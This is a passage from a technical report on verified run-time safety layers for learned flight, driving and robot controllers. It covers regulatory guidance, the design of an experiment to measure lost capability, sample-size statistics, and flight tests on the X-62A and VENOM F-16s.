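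The most relevant change for learned controllers is EASA's June 2026 draft concept paper, which extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). The earlier guidance concentrated on networks that learn from labelled examples and assist or work with people. Consultation on the draft closed on 12 August.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude learned components at levels A and B. Like the FAA, EASA does not allow less rigour simply because a component is part of a larger system. This leaves open whether a verified layer could justify assigning the network a lower level. If not, a learned flight controller at level A would be ineligible however good its safety layer was.

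A joint industry standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, was due in mid-2026 and would at first cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the FAA was concerned that the standard emphasized the development process rather than tests of the finished network.

Neither regulator has a general test for unnecessary interventions in systems with learned controllers. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists questions to ask developers about data, performance, human override and monitoring in service, but none about run-time safety layers, false interventions or the capability that a layer removes. A builder who wants a limit on false interventions or lost capability will have to write it into the system's specification.

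### The nearest equivalent for road vehicles

For self-driving cars, the closest counterpart is UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the sources for the joint aviation standard. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, but does not prescribe a particular kind of safety layer. Developers who use such a layer could include the three-part proof in that argument, along with measured rates of unnecessary braking and the dangers it creates for traffic behind.

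The Uber crash in Tempe shows why a car's safety case should also cover switching. A switch that met F3269's requirement for exactly one source of commands would have determined which system controlled the brakes, removing one of Uber's two reasons for disabling Volvo's emergency braking.

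## Run the tests that could refute the claim

A valid proof shows that a safety layer keeps the machine safe, but engineers need an experiment to measure how much capability the controller loses because of the layer. A decisive experiment would vary the layer and the training independently, so that engineers could tell which of them caused a loss and whether changing both removes it.

### Crossing two layers with two ways of training

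Engineers first build two safety layers for the same machine. One team designs a layer from a model of the machine and the safety requirement, without seeing any learned controller. Another team adjusts the backup, the thresholds and the hand-back rule while a controller trains. Both teams then freeze their layers and verify them under the same assumptions. If one team assumed braking of 4 metres per second squared and the other assumed 5, the second layer might perform better only because its assumption was riskier.

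The engineers then train three groups of new controllers: one without a layer, one with the separately designed layer and one with the jointly designed layer. They test the first group behind each layer and the other two groups only behind the layer they trained with, which gives four combinations of layer and training.

Three more tests put the scores in context:

- **The unfiltered controller** shows what the machine can do when nothing enforces safety.
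- **The backup alone** sets a minimum. If it scores as well as the pair, the learned controller adds nothing, and the absence of a loss means little.
- **The best known safe controller** is the benchmark. Engineers can compute it on a grid for a small machine. For a larger one, they can take the best score from any method that stays safe in the same tests, including planners too slow for real use.

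The comparison has to be fair to the controllers trained without a layer. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe learning, they found three kinds of bias. Some studies gave the safe learners an easier range of starting states. Some made the other learners carry on after a crash, so they also had to learn to recover from states no real machine could escape. Some tuned the new method's settings but not the baseline's. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these biases.

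All three groups therefore need the same starting states, network size, training budget and tuning effort. The group without a layer should also receive a well-chosen penalty for violations, because such a penalty achieved most of the gain in the Crazyflie drone experiments.

### What each result would show

Suppose the best known safe controller scores 100 and the backup alone scores 50. The table shows five results that the experiment might produce.

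| Separate layer, trained without it | Separate layer, trained through it | Joint layer, trained without it | Joint layer, trained through it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 98 | 72 | 99 | Training through a finished layer is enough |
| 70 | 74 | 96 | 98 | The separate layer was the main problem |
| 70 | 76 | 75 | 99 | The layer and the training both have to change |
| 70 | 80 | 78 | 83 | A large loss remains after joint design |
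| 98 | 99 | 98 | 99 | The task does not test the claim |

The strongest case for joint design is a large gain that appears only when both the layer and the training change. Engineers can measure it by comparing how much training through the layer helps with a jointly designed layer and with a separately designed one. If it raises the score from 75 to 99 with the joint layer but only from 70 to 76 with the separate one, the gains are 24 and 6 points, a difference of 18. Estimating this difference combines four averages, so it takes twice as many controllers per combination of layer and training as comparing two averages with the same precision.

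Scores of 98 or 99 everywhere probably mean that the task seldom brought the machine near danger. The engineers should repeat the experiment with a task in which safety and performance conflict.

A final score of 83 counts against the claim, but the loss could come from the joint layer's envelope or from the training. To find out which, engineers can run a slow planner that is allowed to use any path inside the envelope. If the planner reaches only 84, the envelope causes nearly all the loss. If it reaches 99, a good controller exists and the training failed to find it.

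The claim is that a verified layer need not reduce the controller's capability, so its defenders can always answer a bad result by proposing another design. To make the claim refutable, both sides should agree beforehand on the task, the largest acceptable loss of capability, the training budget and the number of redesigns. If every permitted design then exceeds that loss because of its envelope, the result refutes the claim for that machine and the available methods of proof. A higher score from the unfiltered controller would not refute it, because that controller may gain by taking risks.

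They must also agree on what counts as a safe controller. In the earlier example of a car in haze, the verified detector limits the car to 25 kilometres per hour, although a learned controller might drive faster without crashing. The safety layer appears not to reduce capability if the benchmark includes only controllers that can be proved safe with the same detector, but it may reduce capability a lot if the benchmark includes any controller that is in fact safe. The second benchmark tests the claim better because the first leaves out the capability lost when safe driving can't be proved safe.

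### What to record

Engineers should measure task performance over every run. If they average only the runs without a crash, a reckless controller's fast successes raise its score and its failures don't lower it. They should set the score for a failed run before testing and report the number of failures separately.

The number of **engagements per hour** depends on what counts as one engagement. A layer that holds control for 3 seconds on a machine with 20 cycles a second replaces 60 commands in one engagement. If it switches on and off ten times in those 3 seconds, that counts as ten engagements. Engineers should also report the total time the layer spends in control.

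Measuring the **share of nuisance engagements** requires replays. In simulation, engineers can restore the state just before an engagement, switch the layer off and let the learned controller continue. They should repeat this with different permitted disturbances, because an engagement that was needless on a dry road may be necessary on a wet one. If no replay ends in a failure, the engagement was probably a nuisance. For tests on a real machine, they can replay the recorded states in a simulator, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

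The nuisance share can be low because the controller depends on its safety layer. Such a controller may head for the limit at full speed on every run, which makes every engagement necessary. Testing it in simulation with the layer off reveals this dependence.

Leaving out runs that end while the layer is still in control makes the average **time to hand-back** too low, because it removes the longest interventions, including any that would have been permanent. Engineers should count a run that ended after 40 seconds of intervention as "at least 40 seconds".

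**Starts near the edge of the envelope** need their own batch of runs. If only 1 per cent of 4,096 random starts are near the edge, the test includes about 41 of them. Even if none of those fails, the true failure rate near the edge could be as high as 7 per cent.

### How many runs a test needs

If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

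With no failures in 4,096 runs, the number in the *FAITH* humanoid test, the limit on the failure rate is about 0.07 per cent. With two failures, it is about 0.15 per cent. By the same rule, showing that needless engagements occur less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of testing without one. Tests of this kind can expose a wrong assumption in a proof, but they cannot demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that aviation requires.

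It is hard to show that a layer causes no meaningful loss of performance. Many studies report "no significant difference", but this may only mean that they were too small to detect one. Suppose scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 14 per cent of their mean. With 20 runs per arm, the uncertainty in the difference is almost 9 per cent either way, so the test could easily miss a 5 per cent loss.

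Engineers should instead choose the largest loss they would accept, δ, and test whether the data rule out anything bigger. The number of runs per arm is

n = 2 · (1.645 + 0.842)² · (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly passing a layer with a loss of δ to 5 per cent. The 0.842 gives a layer with no loss at all an 80 per cent chance of passing. With σ = 14 per cent and δ = 2 per cent, n is about 610. If the layer really costs 1 per cent, it is closer to the limit, and the same chance of passing takes four times as many runs.

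Using the same starting states and disturbances in both arms can reduce the number of runs needed. Hard starts then lower both scores, so much of the variation cancels in the difference. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 120 pairs are enough.

### Why independently trained controllers matter more than runs

These numbers apply to two particular controllers. To judge a design method, engineers need to know how controllers trained with it usually perform, and training depends partly on chance. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights and the random actions it tries.

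Hamilton and colleagues tested each of their controllers 100 times. Even in the set-ups where dependence on the layer appeared, only some of the ten controllers developed it. The researchers conclude that the seed partly determines whether a controller becomes dependent. An average can hide such differences, because a success rate of 92 per cent could mean that all ten controllers succeed about 92 times in 100, or that nine always succeed and one succeeds only 20 times.

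If k controllers each complete m runs, the variance of their average score is

B²/k + W²/(k · m)

where B is the standard deviation between controllers and W is the standard deviation between runs of one controller. More runs reduce only the second term. Suppose B is 5 per cent of the mean and W is 14 per cent. Ruling out a 2 per cent loss then takes about 84 controllers per arm with 100 runs each. Increasing the runs tenfold, to 1,000 each, reduces the number of controllers only to 78.

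With ten controllers per arm and 100 runs each, the experiment could reliably rule out only losses of about 6 per cent or more. Most of the training experiments described earlier used three to ten controllers per method, which is enough to show large effects, such as the fall in docking success without the layer, but not to rule out small ones.

If a builder plans to use one finished network, repeated runs of that network are the right evidence, but the result does not apply to the next version.

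### Learned agents on the X-62A

Outside the laboratory, the most prominent tests of learned controllers behind a safety layer have used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 on which the US Air Force Test Pilot School tries out experimental control software. The Air Current reports that the aircraft monitors more than 200 limits. When it approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The safety system dates from the 1990s, and the school left it unchanged when it installed learned controllers in 2022. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that the system let the school rate all these flights as low risk.

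The trips make it easy to replace the controller. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes 12 test flights in December 2022, when engineers could revise an agent and fly it again within hours. The agents also learned some limits themselves. A Defense Department update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) says the team trained and tested the agents for compliance with flight limits and collision avoidance "in advance of formal verification methods".

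In September 2023, an agent flew the X-62A in dogfights against a human pilot in an F-16. The U.S. Air Force says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the pilots on board never had to take control from the AI, but the results of the first dogfights are classified. Fortune (2024) reported that some versions were already beating human pilots. That suggests the agents and the safety layer were capable together, but it does not show whether the agents would have done better with wider limits.

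Have Remy, a project with Lockheed Martin in autumn 2025, tested agents that evade simulated missiles. Aerospace America describes about six flights with at least five agents. Each run ended, and the crew took over, when the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded safety parameters. One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* reports that the agents pulled just under 6 g, at the aircraft's limit, and kept above minimum speeds without the pilots intervening. The agents could therefore use nearly all the load the limits allowed. These accounts do not give the number of runs that ended at a safety limit, and participants told Aerospace America that the project was testing whether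 behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to flight, not how many missiles the agents avoided. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the students also gave feedback on new algorithms for monitoring how closely the agents' flying matched the simulations.

In HAVE HEAT, one of two more projects that flew in April 2026, an agent used an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet instead of a simulated aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Even if every attempt succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 10 per cent.

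HAVE HOLIDAYS is more relevant to safety layers. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler reports that it tested an agent from another supplier and "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. Kohler does not explain how the rules work, whether anyone verified them, or how they affected the agent's performance.

### A layer with a proof on the same aircraft

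The X-62A has also flown a layer with a mathematical proof, but with a human at the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests during five flights in September 2024. In each control cycle, their layer simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and finds the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's, giving the backup the share

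λ = exp(−β · h)

The backup has full control when the margin h reaches zero and splits control equally with the pilot when h is 0.69/β. Doubling β halves the margin for an equal split, so the layer interferes later but more abruptly.

The pilots tried to break the limits by pushing against a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, flying at the edge of a forbidden area, and demanding more than the permitted 4 g. The aircraft stayed within the height and position limits every time. It exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g, because the layer limited only the commanded load and the real controls respond in more complicated ways than the model assumes. The proof treats the aircraft as a single point in still air, with eight state variables.

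Singletary and colleagues report two effects that could reduce capability. The layer began to act relatively far from the height floor, and the aircraft bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit. A stronger response near the limit would reduce the bouncing, but it would also take more control from the pilot. They did not compare pilots' scores on a task with the layer on and off, so the size of any loss is unknown.

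### The VENOM F-16s

The X-62A is a single, heavily modified aircraft. DARPA and the Air Force jointly run the VENOM programme (DARPA, 2026), which fits ordinary F-16s with equipment that lets an agent fly them. The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* says that the modified F-16s began flying in June 2026, after months of ground tests, and that an agent first controlled one in July. Pilots stay in the cockpit to monitor the agents.

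DARPA says the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch, and that the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, so the F-16's built-in flight limits presumably still apply. Neither account describes a separate automatic layer like the X-62A's safety trips or gives any figures for the agent's performance. James Valpiani, DARPA's programme manager at the time, said many hard questions remained about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it. The next phase will test several agents in flight, which could provide some of the missing comparisons if the programme publishes them.

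### The evidence by sector

Other groups have tested learned controllers and run-time layers on smaller machines. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of drones for use in cities, whose run-time layer works independently of the unverified autopilot. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) reports on a programme that combined run time assurance with learned control of several satellites. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) tested a neural network and a safety filter on real quadrotors that imitated spacecraft motion.

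The table sets the fighter flights beside cases from earlier sections and counts a layer as verified only if it has a proof.

| Sector | What people flew, drove or used | Was the layer verified? | Did they publish capability with and without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | F-16 collision avoidance, with human pilots | Extensive flight tests | No, mainly saves and accidents |
| Aviation | Learned agents on the X-62A | Long flight record, no public proof | Not in the accounts above |
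| Aviation | Singletary and colleagues' layer on the X-62A, with human pilots | Yes, for a simplified model | No |
| Aviation | Learned agents on VENOM F-16s | No public details | Not in the accounts above |
| Spaceflight | Hamilton and colleagues' simulated docking | The layers enforced a speed limit, not safe docking | Yes, in simulation |
| Driving | Uber's test vehicle in Tempe | No | No, only simulations of one crash |
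| Driving | Synergistic Simplex in a simulator | Yes, for stationary obstacles and working sensors | Yes, in simulation |
| Robotics | Crazyflie drone | Yes, but real model errors exceeded the assumed limit | Yes, in simulation |
| Robotics | *FAITH* humanoid | No | Yes, in simulation |
| Medicine | Hybrid insulin pumps, with conventional algorithms | Clinical trials of the whole system | Not for the layer alone |

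None of these cases combines a verified layer, a complex machine and a measurement precise enough to rule out a meaningful loss, although other published tests may. The *FAITH* double integrator comes closest to the precision needed, but it is a very simple machine. The *FAITH* humanoid is far more complex, but its filter has no proof. Yun and colleagues' simulated quadrotor has a layer with a proof, but nobody knows the best safe score for its task.

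The X-62A program already has the aircraft, the agents and a safety layer whose proof covers a simplified model. A useful next test would score an agent on the same intercepts near a height limit with that layer on and with it off, keeping the older safety trips active in both cases.

Flights alone could not settle the question. Even if scores varied by only 14 per cent, each arm would need 610 runs, or about 180 flights at a rate of 27 intercepts in eight flights. Engineers would have to run the full crossed experiment in simulation, with dozens of independently trained agents, and use fewer flights to check that the simulator correctly predicts the scores and the engagements.
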